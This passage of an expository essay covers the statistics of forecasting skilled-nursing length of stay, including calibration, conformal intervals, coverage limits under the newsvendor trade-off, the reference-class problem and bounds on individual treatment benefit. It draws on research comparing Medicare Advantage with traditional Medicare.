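The usual way to achieve this is to correct the model repeatedly. The analyst, or more often a program, looks for a subgroup and a forecast value where the average stay differs from the forecast by more than α, shifts those forecasts by the difference, and looks again. If the affected patients make up a share w of all patients and their forecasts were off by d days on average, the correction lowers the mean squared error by w × d². In the 14/26 example, correcting the forecast for patients who live alone lowers the error by 0.5 × 36 = 18, and correcting it for the other half removes the remaining 18. Since the error cannot fall below zero, the process must end. The 2017 paper proves that a multicalibrated model exists for any collection of large subgroups, and that it needs to be only slightly more complex than the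 descriptions of the subgroups.

The subgroups have to be large because averages in small ones are unreliable. If stays within a subgroup have a standard deviation of 10 days, the standard error of the average is one day for 100 patients but 2.5 days for 16. An analyst who shifted the forecast to match those 16 patients would often be fitting it to chance variation.

The guarantee also applies only to the subgroups in the collection. A model can be calibrated for women over 80 and for patients with diabetes but still be off by several days for women over 80 with diabetes, unless the developer included that combination. Narrower combinations contain fewer patients, and the numbers become too small for reliable estimates long before a subgroup shrinks to one patient. Developers cannot include a subgroup defined by something nobody recorded.

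### Intervals that cover the right share of patients

Another approach, conformal prediction, keeps the forecast and puts a range around it. It can be used with any model, good or bad. In the simplest version, the analyst takes past patients whose records were not used to fit the model and calculates how many days off the forecast was for each. With 99 such patients and a target of 90 per cent, she sorts the errors from smallest to largest and takes the 90th. If it is 12 days, every new patient gets an interval of 12 days either side of the forecast, so the woman with the broken hip gets 5 to 29 days.

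The guarantee behind this interval assumes that the new patient is exchangeable with the 99 past ones, meaning that the order in which the 100 people arrived carries no information about their stays. Her miss is then equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 100, so it has at least a 90 per cent chance of being among the smallest 90. In general, with n past patients and a target share of 1 − α, the analyst takes the miss whose rank is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The guarantee holds even if the model is poor, but the intervals will be wide.

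However, the 90 per cent is a share of all patients. The intervals could contain the actual stay for 95 per cent of patients in a large group of straightforward cases and only 70 per cent in a group a quarter of that size, and the overall share would still be 90 per cent. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) warns that whole subgroups of patients could receive inaccurate predictions in this way.

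*In-sample calibration yields conformal calibration guarantees* (2025) compared several methods for predicting the length of stays in Swiss intensive care units. All three of its main methods had the right coverage overall, but one produced intervals that contained the actual stay too often when the input variable was low and too rarely when it was high. The other two had about the right coverage at both ends, so a better method can fix errors along a variable that the analyst has and checks. A related weakness of the simple method is that it gives every patient an interval of the same width, however hard the stay is to predict. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction via Bayesian Uncertainty Weighting for Hierarchical Healthcare Data* (2026) addresses this in forecasts of hospital stays by widening or narrowing each interval according to a second model's uncertainty about the patient.

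Mathematicians have proved that no useful method can guarantee, whatever the population is like, that its intervals will contain the actual stay 90 per cent of the time for every individual profile. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives an exact statement for populations in which no single profile has a positive probability, as when one of the characteristics varies continuously. In such a population, a method with this guarantee would have to produce intervals that, for every profile, include any given length of stay with a probability of at least 90 per cent. If stays could last up to 100 days, the intervals would have to be at least 90 days long on average. With no upper limit on stays, their expected length would be infinite.

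The reason is that the records almost certainly contain nobody with exactly this woman's profile. The data therefore cannot rule out that people exactly like her stay three days, or 90, even if everyone slightly different from her stays about 17. A method that must be right in every possible population has to allow for all these cases. *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (2025) cites similar impossibility results for estimating the mean or median stay for a given profile, so the difficulty is not limited to intervals.

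Analysts can avoid the impossibility theorem by adding an assumption or accepting a weaker guarantee. The common assumption is smoothness, meaning that patients with nearly the same characteristics stay for nearly the same time. Coverage for each profile can then approach 90 per cent as the data grow. Smoothness is reasonable for age, since 82-year-olds and 83-year-olds recover at much the same rate, but less so for a mobility score if one point separates patients who can reach the bathroom alone from those who need help. Alternatively, analysts can sort patients into a few broad profiles and calculate an interval for each. The theorem does not apply to these profiles because each has many past patients, but the interval again describes a group. Under either approach, a profile contains only recorded characteristics, so the hidden difference in the 14/26 example would remain even with perfect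 coverage for every profile.

### Calibration in another place or year

A calibration check applies to the group of patients it was run on. The Milliman study found a gap between Cambridge (21 days) and Long Island (35 days). A model that forecast 28 days in both areas would be calibrated for an equal mix of their patients, but its forecast would be seven days too long in Cambridge and seven days too short in Long Island.

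*Prolonged Length of Stay After Lung Resection* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much calibration can change between hospitals. The study used records of 536 patients treated in Shanghai from 2021 to 2024 to build a model predicting whether a patient would stay more than four days after surgery. The calibration slope was 0.93 in the internal check. It was 1.11 for 184 patients treated at the same hospital in 2025, although with so few patients the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.70 to 1.60. For 626 patients at a hospital in Seoul, it was 0.57. Setting aside a small error in the average, a slope of 0.57 means that the true risk was about 69 per cent when the model predicted 80 per cent, and about 31 per cent when it predicted 20 per cent.

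The average prediction in Seoul was close to the observed rate, so anyone who compared only the averages would have missed this. The Seoul surgeons removed a whole lobe of the lung from 53 per cent of their patients, compared with 13 per cent of the patients whose data were used to build the model. Zhu and colleagues add that a four-day threshold may not represent the same state of recovery or discharge process in both places.

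A model can also lose its calibration while still ranking patients about as well as before. In *Validation of a prediction model for postpartum hospital use in geographic contexts*, Glazer, Lindley and colleagues (2026) applied a model built on births in New York City to about 880,000 births in South Carolina and Florida. The model predicts which mothers will return to hospital or visit an emergency department within 30 days. Its AUROC was 0.68 in South Carolina and 0.69 in Florida, almost the same as in New York, but it overestimated the risk in both states, with calibration slopes of 0.64 and 0.63. Resetting the intercept with local data removed much of the error. That correction is simple, but someone first has to collect local outcomes and notice the miscalibration.

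Time alone can shift the average. A model in *Validation of a prognostic model for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD)* had a nearly perfect calibration slope of 0.99 on more recent patients, but its intercept was 0.28, so a predicted risk of 20 per cent meant an actual risk of about 25 per cent. The pandemic caused a larger shift in length of stay. *Do discharge delays explain longer stays at veterans health administration hospitals?* found that hospital stays before a move to facility-based care were 23 per cent longer in the third pandemic year than in the year before the pandemic, after adjustment for differences between patients. Forecasts fitted to the earlier records would have been much too short.

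Calibration sometimes lasts. In *Prediction of prolonged length of stay on the intensive care unit*, a model fitted to German trauma patients from 2014 to 2018 predicted that 20.8 per cent of those treated from 2019 to 2022 would have a prolonged stay, and 19.8 per cent did. Even so, its developers recommend continuing to check it. Nobody can tell in advance whether a model will stay calibrated, as this one did and the Shanghai one did not.

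Zhang, Do and Lee (2026), in *Improving External Prediction in New Clusters with Mixed-Effects Models*, divide the squared error in a new hospital into error in the estimated effects of patient characteristics, the hospital's own tendency towards longer or shorter stays, and ordinary variation among its patients. More data from the original hospitals reduce only the first of these. In one of their simulations, the other two contributed 5 units of squared error between them. The better of two models had a total error of 5.45 when trained on 1,000 patients from 10 hospitals, and 5.05 when trained on 1,000 from 50 hospitals. Using data from more hospitals therefore helped, but the error could not fall below 5 without outcomes from the new hospital.

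An insurer that has used a forecasting tool for years has the outcomes and could publish a calibration plot for each region and year. naviHealth does not appear to have done so for nH Predict. The closest public evidence is Leibensberger's account of the health plan in the Northeast. If the tool's target was also its forecast there, the forecast was badly calibrated at first and nearly calibrated by 2019, but only because stays had become shorter. Stays may have shortened partly because staff were working towards the target.

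## What a group forecast says about one patient

Suppose somebody solved the problems with the records and calibration, and the model now forecasts the exact distribution of days needed by patients with this woman's recorded characteristics. An insurer setting a coverage limit still has to pick one number from that distribution, and the forecast does not show where she falls in it.

### A limit at the average

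In this invented example, the number of days of care patients need follows a log-normal distribution with a median of 17 days and a log-scale standard deviation of σ = 0.6. The mean is 17 × exp(0.6²/2), or about 20.4 days. If the insurer ends everyone's coverage at the mean, 38 per cent of patients will still need care, for another 12.6 days on average.

This limit balances only in the insurer's totals. There is an average of 4.8 missing days per patient and an equal average of surplus days, which the limit allows but the patient does not need. The missing and surplus days belong to different people, so a patient who needs 33 days does not benefit when another patient recovers a week before the limit.

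An insurer that wanted to end coverage too early for only 5 per cent of patients would need to set the limit at the 95th percentile, which is 17 × exp(0.6 × 1.645), or about 46 days. That is more than twice the average, and most patients would need far less.

The forecast also becomes outdated during the stay. A patient who still needs care on day 20 will need another 12 or 13 days on average, for a total of nearly 33. The forecast was right when she arrived, but by day 20 most of the patients who needed only brief care have dropped out of the comparison. The same calculation on day 10 or day 30 also gives about 13 more days. Reaching the average is therefore no sign that a patient's need for care is about to end.

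This depends on needed days having a long right tail. If they followed a bell curve with the same mean and a standard deviation of five days, a patient who still needed care on day 20 would need only about four more. Recorded stays have a long right tail, and needed days probably do too, though nobody has measured them.

### The value judgement in a limit

Choosing a limit resembles the newsvendor problem in operations research, in which a seller must decide how many newspapers to stock before knowing how many people will want one. *Survey of Data-driven Newsvendor* (2024) gives the standard loss function. With Y for the days a patient needs and L for the limit, it becomes

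cost = c_u × max(Y − L, 0) + c_o × max(L − Y, 0)

Here c_u is the cost of a missing day and c_o the cost of a surplus day. Let F(L) be the share of patients who need no more than L days. Moving the limit one day later gives a needed day to the remaining 1 − F(L), which saves c_u × (1 − F(L)) per patient on average. It also adds a surplus day for everyone else, at a cost of c_o × F(L). The move is worthwhile until the two amounts are equal, so the best fixed limit satisfies

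F(L) = c_u / (c_u + c_o)

If a missing day is nine times as bad as a surplus day, the best limit is the 90th percentile, about 37 days. The table shows what different limits would do in the example, and how many times as bad as a surplus day a missing day would have to be to justify each.

| Limit | Patients cut short | Missing days per patient cut short | Surplus days, averaged over all patients | Cost of a missing day relative to a surplus day |
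|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 days | 75% | 13.0 | 0.8 | one third |
| 17 days (median) | 50% | 12.5 | 2.9 | equal |
| 20.4 days (mean) | 38% | 12.6 | 4.8 | 1.6 times |
| 37 days | 10% | 13.7 | 17.7 | 9 times |
| 46 days | 5% | 14.7 | 26.0 | 19 times |

An insurer that cuts everyone off at the mean is therefore acting as if a missing day were 1.6 times as bad as a surplus one. Probably nobody chose that ratio. It follows from how spread out the patients' needs are, and in a group with σ = 1 it would be about 2.2. If a missing day is actually nine times as bad, a limit at the mean is as bad as 48 surplus days per patient, compared with 30 for a limit at 37 days.

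In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) argues that a forecaster who must give a single number needs to know in advance how errors will be scored, or which feature of the distribution to report, such as the mean or a quantile. A request for "the expected length of stay" specifies such a feature, but for a forecast. Someone who reuses the answer as a limit may never have considered the consequences of errors.

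Covering too few days and covering too many also affect different parties. A patient who loses a needed day may fall at home or pay for the day herself. A surplus day costs the plan a day's rate if it pays the facility by the day. Decision-makers using the same perfect forecast could therefore choose different limits. A plan that considered only its own spending might count a missing day as a third as bad as a surplus one, and so choose 11 days. Someone who put the patient first might choose 37 or 46.

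The cost of covering more days than a patient needs depends on whether anyone checks the patient before the limit. If patients leave when they stop needing care, a high limit wastes very little, so the best limit is very high. Medicare's 100-day maximum works roughly like this, because coverage also requires the patient to need skilled care each day. In the example, fewer than 2 patients in 1,000 would need more than 100 days.

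The cost rule minimises average cost, which is a sensible aim for a budget but is not one of Medicare's coverage conditions. A 37-day limit could be the best fixed limit at a ratio of nine to one and still deny one patient in ten some of the days she is entitled to.

An insurer can apply the rule separately to each set of recorded characteristics, and *Optimal Feature-Based Newsvendor Policies under Censored Demand* (2026) shows how to do this when some demand goes unrecorded. A shop that sells out records its sales but not the demand it couldn't meet. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, a modified loss function still gives the right quantile. Coverage records have the same gap, because a patient whose coverage stopped on day 17 may have needed 18 days or 40. An insurer could try a similar correction, but it would have to show that comparable assumptions hold for its own patients.

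### Which group she belongs to

The example depends on there being one right group for this woman. Suppose the records show that the median need is 17 days for women over 80 with a broken hip, 21 for hip patients with diabetes, and 14 for hip patients who can walk a short way with a frame by the third week. She belongs to all three groups, and all three medians are correct. Using only patients who match her on every point would not help, because too few would be left to average. Philosophers call the problem of choosing which group to use the reference-class problem.

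Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, illustrates it with Karl, a student about to take a statistics exam. One could estimate his risk of failing from how often he fails his other exams, or from how often other students fail statistics. Both estimates are defensible, but they will usually differ. Combining them properly is possible in principle, but it requires advanced mathematics and is very hard in practice. For this woman, one might similarly base the estimate on her own recovery after an earlier operation or on other people's recoveries after a broken hip.

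The reference class problem arises for the frequentist theory of probability, which defines a probability as a proportion in a group. Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that other theories have their own versions of it, including the one that treats probabilities as degrees of belief. A doctor who treats a probability as a degree of belief must still decide which facts should determine it. *Reference class problem and probabilities in the individual case* (2023) takes up Hájek's argument in a debate about individual patients.

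The estimates might converge on a single value if analysts kept adding relevant facts. Dawid calls this value the "deep" risk, and he sees little evidence that it exists.

He then tries starting from the individual forecasts and testing them against group frequencies. The forecasts must be calibrated in every subset of cases that someone could pick out using the forecaster's own information. If two forecasters with the same information both pass, their forecasts must converge as the sequence of cases grows without limit. This almost determines an individual probability, but only in the long run. A forecaster could change the forecasts for any finite number of people and still pass. In the example, 17 per cent of patients need more than 30 days, but an insurer could give this one woman a probability of 90 per cent and still pass the tests.

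Any such probability also depends on the information behind it. If a forecaster gives many patients a 40 per cent chance of needing care after some date, a better-informed forecaster will give some of them a higher chance and some a lower one, but the average will still be 40 per cent. Dawid concludes that anyone with the fuller information should use it. By day 17, the staff know more about this woman than anyone did at admission, so the original forecast can be the wrong one to use now even if it was valid given what was known then.

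One argument for deliberately using less information is that forecasts based on a few simple characteristics are easier to test. Dawid suggests that a statute could list the characteristics that count. Someone could still appeal because the forecast left out a relevant fact, but Dawid would expect the appellant to make that case. Medicare instead requires an individual assessment, and in a fast appeal the plan has to prove that ending coverage is correct.

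### Margins of error for one person

Some critics have tried to quantify the weakness of individual forecasts. In 2007, Hart, Michie and Cooke examined two tools that estimate a violent offender's risk of reoffending. In one middle category of the first tool, 35 per cent of 116 people had reoffended. Hart and his colleagues calculated a 95 per cent confidence interval for the group, a routine step, and got 27 to 44 per cent. For a single member of the group they gave an interval of 3 to 91 per cent, and concluded that the results were "virtually meaningless" for individuals.

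Imrey and Dawid (2015), in *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk*, show that the second interval is a mistake. Hart and his colleagues took the formula for a group and set the number of people to one, but kept the reoffending rate at 35 per cent. One person either reoffends or does not, so the observed rate could only be 0 or 100 per cent. The formula is also unreliable for very small samples. With one person and a true risk of 20 per cent, its 95 per cent interval contains the true value only 80 per cent of the time. The most important objection is that the formula estimates a group's risk, whatever the sample size, and not an individual's.

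No other formula would work with these data either. In one of the commentary's examples, 60 per cent of a population reoffends. Everyone might have a 60 per cent risk, or 60 per cent might be certain to reoffend and the rest certain not to. If researchers observe each person once, the two populations produce the same data. Researchers could tell the populations apart only by observing the same people repeatedly. That is feasible for migraines or seizures, but an insurer's records contain only one recovery from a given broken hip.

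The commentary therefore distinguishes a patient's individual risk, which is specific to her, from her "individualized" risk, which is the average risk of people who share her recorded characteristics. Prediction tools produce individualized risks. An insurer can estimate this average precisely, and it may be the best available guess about her, but the precision applies to the group's average and not to her own risk.

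When a forecast is a number of days, a prediction interval is a legitimate way to express the uncertainty that worried Hart and his colleagues. In the log-normal example, data on 10,000 past patients would give a 95 per cent confidence interval for the mean of about 20.1 to 20.6 days. The prediction interval for the next patient is much wider, because the middle 90 per cent of patients need between 6 and 46 days. A hundred times as much data would make the confidence interval ten times narrower but leave the prediction interval the same. A report that gives "20.4 days, plus or minus 0.3" may be accurate about the average, but a family could easily mistake it for a forecast about their mother.

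### Equally accurate models that disagree

Models that are about equally accurate overall can also give the same patient different forecasts, which machine learning researchers call predictive multiplicity. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) cites earlier findings that the disagreement is greatest near decision boundaries. If one model forecasts 18 days and another 22, the difference hardly matters for planning beds, but it can mean four fewer days of coverage for a patient whose insurer ends coverage when the forecast runs out.

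Similarly accurate models can make different predictions about the same person, but how often they do varies. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) found that two such models, picked at random from a pool, gave the same person the same prediction 91 per cent of the time. All the models agreed for nearly 70 per cent of people, and most of the others were borderline cases.

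*A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) found more disagreement among models for hospital patients. A random forest and a logistic regression disagreed in 5.7 per cent of patient subgroups. Among five models, at least one pair disagreed in 42.4 per cent of subgroups, but this figure probably overstates the problem because not all five met the study's standard for similar accuracy. The study also ranked the subgroups by how much the models disagreed, but the ranking in one part of the data was almost unrelated to the ranking in another (correlation 0.03). A hospital could not rely on such a ranking to tell which patients are most exposed to this disagreement.

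Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, show that much of this disagreement is avoidable. Their method deals with the probabilities of yes-or-no events, but the same idea can be illustrated with days. Suppose that for a tenth of patients, model A forecasts 14 days and model B forecasts 22. These patients have only one actual average, so at least one model must be off by four days or more. If the average is 20, the analyst adds six days to A's forecasts for this group, the same kind of correction as in multicalibration, and then looks for another large group on which the models disagree. At the end of the process, both models are at least as accurate as before and give nearly the same forecast for almost every patient.

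In the first practical tests, Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025), in *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*, ran the procedure 4,517 times on data on subjects such as crime, income and credit. It never took more than seven rounds and nearly always removed the disagreement completely. When an analyst reconciles several models, the result can depend on the order. On one set of income data, the final squared error was 0.155 with one order and 0.146 with another. So some arbitrariness remains, although an analyst could presumably reconcile the two results in turn.

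Roth and colleagues say that their method guarantees agreement but not truth. In the 14/26 example, two models that both forecast 20 days for every patient already agree, so there is nothing to reconcile.

They also consider the few people about whom the models still disagree, such as an imaginary man called Kasey, who gets little comfort from hearing that the models agree about 99 per cent of other people. Because such cases are rare, they suggest sending each one to a panel of experts, or using whichever forecast is more favourable to the person. An insurer could likewise ask a physician to examine the patient, or use the later date. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, 2026) proposes that developers tell the organisations using a model how much similar models disagree about each person. This would help a reviewer, provided that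 she does not take agreement as proof that the forecast is right.

### From groups to individuals in court

Courts face the same step from group to individual whenever a scientist testifies. In *Group to Individual (G2i) Inference in Scientific Expert Testimony*, Faigman, Monahan and Slobogin (2014) divide expert evidence into two kinds. Framework evidence describes what research has found about people or events in general, while diagnostic evidence addresses whether the case in court is an instance of that finding. Faigman and his colleagues want judges to apply different standards to the two, because an expert qualified to give one may not be qualified to give the other.

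In one of their examples, a 38-year-old woman with breast cancer sues her doctor for not recommending a mammogram. The doctor's expert testifies that, according to research, the best age for the test is between 40 and 50. The patient's expert knows the research but has seen hundreds of patients, some with similar histories, and thinks this woman should have had the test at 35. The first expert gives framework evidence and the second gives diagnostic evidence. Neither opinion refutes the other, because the research could be right about women in general and the doctor could still have been negligent.

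In a dispute over continued coverage, a length-of-stay forecast is framework evidence. A reviewer who says that this woman no longer needs daily skilled care is making a diagnostic claim, which requires evidence about this woman. Faigman and colleagues limit their proposals to civil and criminal trials because administrative hearings often have different rules of evidence, but they think much of their analysis could apply to those hearings too.

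Applying a group finding to one person should be easier in a coverage dispute than in many trials. The MacArthur Foundation Research Network on Law and Neuroscience gives the example of someone who develops leukaemia after exposure to benzene, where it is extremely difficult to determine whether the benzene caused it. Examining the patient does not reveal the cause. In a coverage dispute, a therapist can watch the patient try to walk to the bathroom and a nurse can look at her heel, so the insurer has less excuse than a court for relying on the group finding alone.

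### Clinicians also reason from groups

A defender of the models could reply that the therapist also reasons from a group. When she says this woman needs another week, she is drawing on patients she remembers. They are far fewer than the records in a large database, and she may remember them selectively. Faigman and colleagues accept that evidence based on years of experience raises the same problem as evidence from controlled research. A clinician who decides without a model still uses a reference class, and it may be harder to tell which one.

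The therapist may also forecast less accurately than a statistical rule. Since the psychologist Paul Meehl compared expert judgement with statistical prediction in 1954, research has often found that simple statistical rules predict at least as well as experts. Dawid cites Meehl when he warns that practitioners' confident judgements "can be very far from being valid". Imrey and Dawid add that a tool with explicit scores at least lets people measure its errors. Informal judgements vary too, and leaving that variation unmeasured does not make them better. Imrey and Dawid also point out that predictions can bring large collective benefits without being very accurate for individuals.

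These are good reasons to trust a well-tested model over a clinician's guess when a facility plans its beds or a family needs to know roughly when to expect a patient home. They do not justify setting a patient's coverage limit at the forecast. In the log-normal example, the forecast is perfect and no clinician with the same information could improve on it, yet a limit at the mean still ends coverage for 38 per cent of patients before they recover.

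The clinician on day 17 also has a different task, which is mainly to establish what the patient can do now and what care they need, and to look ahead only a couple of days. She can get this wrong, and her employer may gain from keeping a bed full. A model that used the nurses' and therapists' latest notes might do it better. To test this, researchers would have to give the model and the clinicians the same notes and compare both with a careful independent assessment. A model's success at forecasting whole stays from admission records would be weak evidence about how it compares with clinicians on this task.

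The original forecast can still help a reviewer decide which cases to examine. In the example, fewer than 8 patients in 100 still need care after day 40, so a patient who is still in the facility then is unusual, and her case is worth examining closely. If she still needs care, the examination should show that she still qualifies.

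## Why the average benefit of more care does not settle one patient's benefit

A length-of-stay model forecasts how long a patient will stay under ordinary care. It could forecast every stay to the day without showing whether another week would help a particular patient.

### Two possible outcomes for each patient

Statisticians write Y(1) for a patient's outcome with a treatment and Y(0) for her outcome without it, and call the two her potential outcomes. Here the treatment is one more week of covered stay, starting on day 17, and its effect on her is Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) calls this the fundamental problem of causal inference.

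Suppose two women have the same recorded characteristics and the same 17-day forecast, and we count the days each spends at home over the next 60. The first has stopped improving and could manage at home with a visiting therapist. She would spend all 60 days at home if she left now but only 53 if she stayed another week, so the effect of the extra week is −7 days. The second will soon be able to walk to the bathroom without help. If she left now, she would fall and spend 25 days in hospital and a second facility, leaving 35 at home. If she stayed another week, she would learn to walk safely and spend 53 days at home, so the effect is +18 days.

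The conditional average treatment effect is the average effect among people with the same recorded characteristics x:

τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]

If half the patients with this profile resemble one woman and half resemble the other, τ(x) is 5.5 days. An insurer that knew this number exactly could correctly say that the extra week helps such patients on average, but it would be wrong to say that the week helps the woman who has stopped gaining.

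The treatment in this definition is coverage. A patient whose coverage ends may pay to stay, so the effect of losing a week of coverage depends partly on her savings.

### What an average effect of zero allows

Suppose 20 per cent of patients return to hospital within 30 days, with or without the extra week, so the average effect on readmission is zero. Each column of the table describes a population of 100 patients that would produce this result.

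| | Week affects nobody | Week affects some | Week affects as many as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to hospital either way | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Return only without the extra week | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Return only with the extra week | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Stay out of hospital either way | 80 | 70 | 60 |

The week could send a patient back to hospital if, for example, she caught an infection in the facility. In all three populations, 20 patients return with the week and 20 without it. The share whom the week keeps out of hospital could therefore be anything from 0 to 20 per cent, and a larger study would not narrow the range.

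The general formula is short. Let p₀ be the readmission rate without the week and p₁ the rate with it. Patients whom the week helps must all be among those who would return without it, so their share is at most p₀. They must also be among those who would stay out with it, so their share is at most 1 − p₁. And because p₀ − p₁ equals the share helped minus the share harmed, at least p₀ − p₁ must benefit. The share helped therefore lies between

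max(0, p₀ − p₁) and min(p₀, 1 − p₁)

A randomised trial gives good estimates of p₀ and p₁. Patients get the extra week at random, so the two groups are alike on average, and the difference between their outcomes estimates the average effect. The same comparison works within a subgroup, such as women over 80. But each patient is still in only one group. *Sharp symbolic nonparametric bounds for measures of benefit* (2023) notes that, contrary to a common misunderstanding, even a randomised trial cannot determine the probability that a treatment benefits someone without strong, untestable assumptions.

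Recorded characteristics can narrow the range. Suppose half the patients live alone, and the extra week lowers their readmission rate from 30 to 10 per cent. For the other half, who live with family, it raises the rate from 10 to 30 per cent. The overall rate is still 20 per cent with or without the extra week. Applying the formula to each half and averaging the results shows that the week helps between 10 and 20 per cent of all patients, so the analyst can now rule out the possibility that it helps nobody.

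More detail about patients eventually stops improving estimates of the share whom a treatment harms. *Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning* (2025) shows that one well-chosen split into two groups gives the best possible lower limit on that share, and another gives the best possible upper limit. Kallus proves that data can determine the exact share only in special cases, where for practically every patient profile the outcome is certain under at least one of the two options.

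Even the best possible rule could therefore be wrong for some patients. In the example, an insurer would do best on average by giving the extra week only to patients who live alone, which would reduce readmissions to 10 per cent in both halves. But every patient who was still readmitted might have avoided it under the opposite decision.

### Looking for patients who benefit more

A treatment's effect can vary from one person or group to another, which researchers call heterogeneity of treatment effects. They have traditionally studied it by splitting a trial's patients by one characteristic at a time and comparing the effects. This method produces many false positives. If a treatment works equally well for everyone and a researcher runs 20 independent tests at the usual 5 per cent level, the chance of at least one false positive is 64 per cent. Real differences are also easy to miss because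 each subgroup contains only some of the trial's patients. A patient also belongs to several subgroups, and the estimates for those subgroups may conflict, which is known as the reference-class problem.

In 2020, an expert panel published the Predictive Approaches to Treatment Effect Heterogeneity (PATH) statement, which recommends models that combine several patient characteristics. *Predictive Modeling of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in RCTs* (Selby, Maas and colleagues, 2025) describes the statement's two approaches.

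In risk modelling, the analyst predicts each patient's risk of the bad outcome, sorts the trial's patients by that risk, often into four equal groups, and compares treated with untreated patients in each group. High-risk patients often have more to gain. A treatment that cuts everyone's risk by a quarter lowers a 40 per cent risk to 30 per cent, but a 4 per cent risk only to 3 per cent. The panel recommends this approach whenever a trial shows an overall effect, preferably with a risk model already validated elsewhere. *Beyond One-Variable-at-a-Time Subgroup Analyses* applies the approach to a large stroke trial, but had to build its risk model from the trial's own data.

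Effect modelling estimates τ(x) directly, either with a regression that lets the treatment effect depend on patients' characteristics or with machine learning. A causal forest, for example, resembles a random forest, but its trees split patients where the difference in outcomes between treated and untreated patients changes most. The panel recommends effect modelling when researchers already have good reason to expect that certain characteristics alter the effect. If they include many candidate characteristics, they can easily mistake chance patterns for real ones.

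Selby and colleagues reviewed 65 reports that cited the PATH statement and modelled data from 162 trials. They judged 20 of the 23 risk analyses that claimed varying effects to be credible (87 per cent), but only 10 of the 31 effect analyses (32 per cent). The gap is partly due to the scoring, which favours analyses that, like risk modelling, test one factor with strong prior support. Two of the reviewers had also been closely involved in the statement. A more basic problem was that the effect models often disagreed. Two teams applied causal forests to the same pair of blood pressure trials, and only one found that the effect varied. In another analysis, some algorithms gave different answers when the researchers changed only the random starting point.

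Checking a model on new patients helps a great deal. Nine of the ten credible effect analyses had done so, usually with another trial. Such models can be useful because an average effect of zero can hide effects large enough to change treatment. In trials on patients in hospital with COVID-19, high-dose heparin had no overall benefit, but the 60 per cent of patients at lower risk seemed to benefit, while those at the highest risk seemed to be harmed.

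The heparin trials also show why a high risk of readmission does not prove that a patient would benefit from another week of care. In three other trials with high rates of the bad outcome, Selby and colleagues found no benefit in the highest-risk group, perhaps because those patients were already too ill for the treatment to help. A forecast of problems after discharge is a reason for a reviewer to give the case attention, but the problems may occur whether the patient leaves on day 17 or day 24.

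No large trials appear to have randomly assigned patients to an extra week in a skilled nursing facility. Research on shorter stays instead relies on comparisons in which early discharge was not randomly assigned.

### Shorter stays in private plans

The largest recent comparison favours the private plans. In *Postacute Care Use and Outcomes Among Medicare Advantage vs Traditional Medicare Beneficiaries*, Roy, Hutchins and colleagues (2025) used records of about 7.3 million people hospitalised in 2015 or 2021. Enrolment in private plans grew from 32 to 46 per cent over that period. The researchers identified private plan members in 2021 whose characteristics suggested they would probably have been in traditional Medicare in 2015, and compared changes in this group with changes among similar people who remained in traditional Medicare.

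Besides the 6.3-day difference in facility stays, the researchers found that patients in private plans had a readmission rate 1.5 percentage points lower over the 100 days after leaving the hospital, a death rate 0.3 points lower, and 1.9 more days outside hospitals and nursing facilities. Facility patients were also 2.7 points more likely to improve in daily activities.

This is good evidence that the plans did not do widespread net harm, although some of the apparent benefit may come from differences between the groups. Even after matching, the share of the private-plan group who also had Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes, fell from 44 per cent in 2015 to 21 per cent in 2021, while in the comparison group it fell only from 20 to 12 per cent. Roy and colleagues adjusted for this, but poorer patients may differ in ways that the records do not capture. The study also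 left out anyone who had been in hospital or received facility or home health care in the previous 100 days. It had little information about family caregivers, and its outcomes would not show, for example, that a daughter had given up work to look after her mother.

Even taken at face value, the results are consistent with a wide range of individual effects. About 22.8 per cent of the private-plan group returned to hospital in 2021, compared with an estimated 24.3 per cent had they been in traditional Medicare. By the formula above, the share who returned only because they were in a private plan could be from zero to 22.8 per cent. The top of that range is very implausible, but the averages do not rule it out.

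*Spending On Postacute Care After Hospitalization In Commercial Insurance And Medicare* (2019) compared patients with commercial insurance and patients with Medicare around age 65, when most Americans join Medicare. The two groups are probably similar in health. Medicare spent more on care after a hospital stay, but readmission rates did not differ. This result may not apply to an 82-year-old with a broken hip, because 65-year-olds may recover faster.

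The 5.1-day difference among patients with hip fractures comes from *Comparing post-acute rehabilitation use, length of stay, and outcomes*, which is closer to her case. Its analysts reweighted the patients to make the two groups more alike and compared people within the same facilities. Private-plan patients also received about 12 fewer minutes of therapy a day, but were less likely to return to hospital. Werner, Konetzka and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of Medicare copayments for skilled nursing facilities*, object that healthier people may have joined the private plans, which would explain both the shorter stays and the better outcomes.

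*Assessment of Differences in Inpatient Rehabilitation Services for Length of Stay* (Cao, Nie and colleagues, 2020), a study of rehabilitation hospitals, gives some support to this objection. It found that private-plan patients with hip fractures had stays 0.85 per cent shorter and were 5 per cent more likely to return to the community. The difference in a two-week stay would be about three hours, which can hardly explain the better outcomes. This suggests that the patients, or the arrangements for their discharge, differed in other ways.

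Results for care at home are more mixed. In *Differences in Home Health Services and Outcomes*, Prusynski, D'Alonzo and colleagues (2024) compared about 285,000 patients. Those in private plans had fewer visits and were less likely to improve in mobility and self-care, though more of them remained in the community afterwards. But Roy and colleagues found that private-plan patients were 2.5 points more likely to improve in function during home health care.

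*Specialization of Home Health Agencies to Deliver Care for Medicare Advantage Patients* examined agencies that concentrate on private-plan patients. Their patients received care for 15 fewer days. Hospital admissions were no higher during that care, but they were 2.1 points higher in the 30 days after it ended, and the gap grew to 4.1 points by 90 days. Counting admissions only during care would have missed this difference.

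All these studies compare whole insurance arrangements. Private plans also coordinate care and choose which facilities to contract with, so none of the studies isolates the effect of ending a stay earlier.

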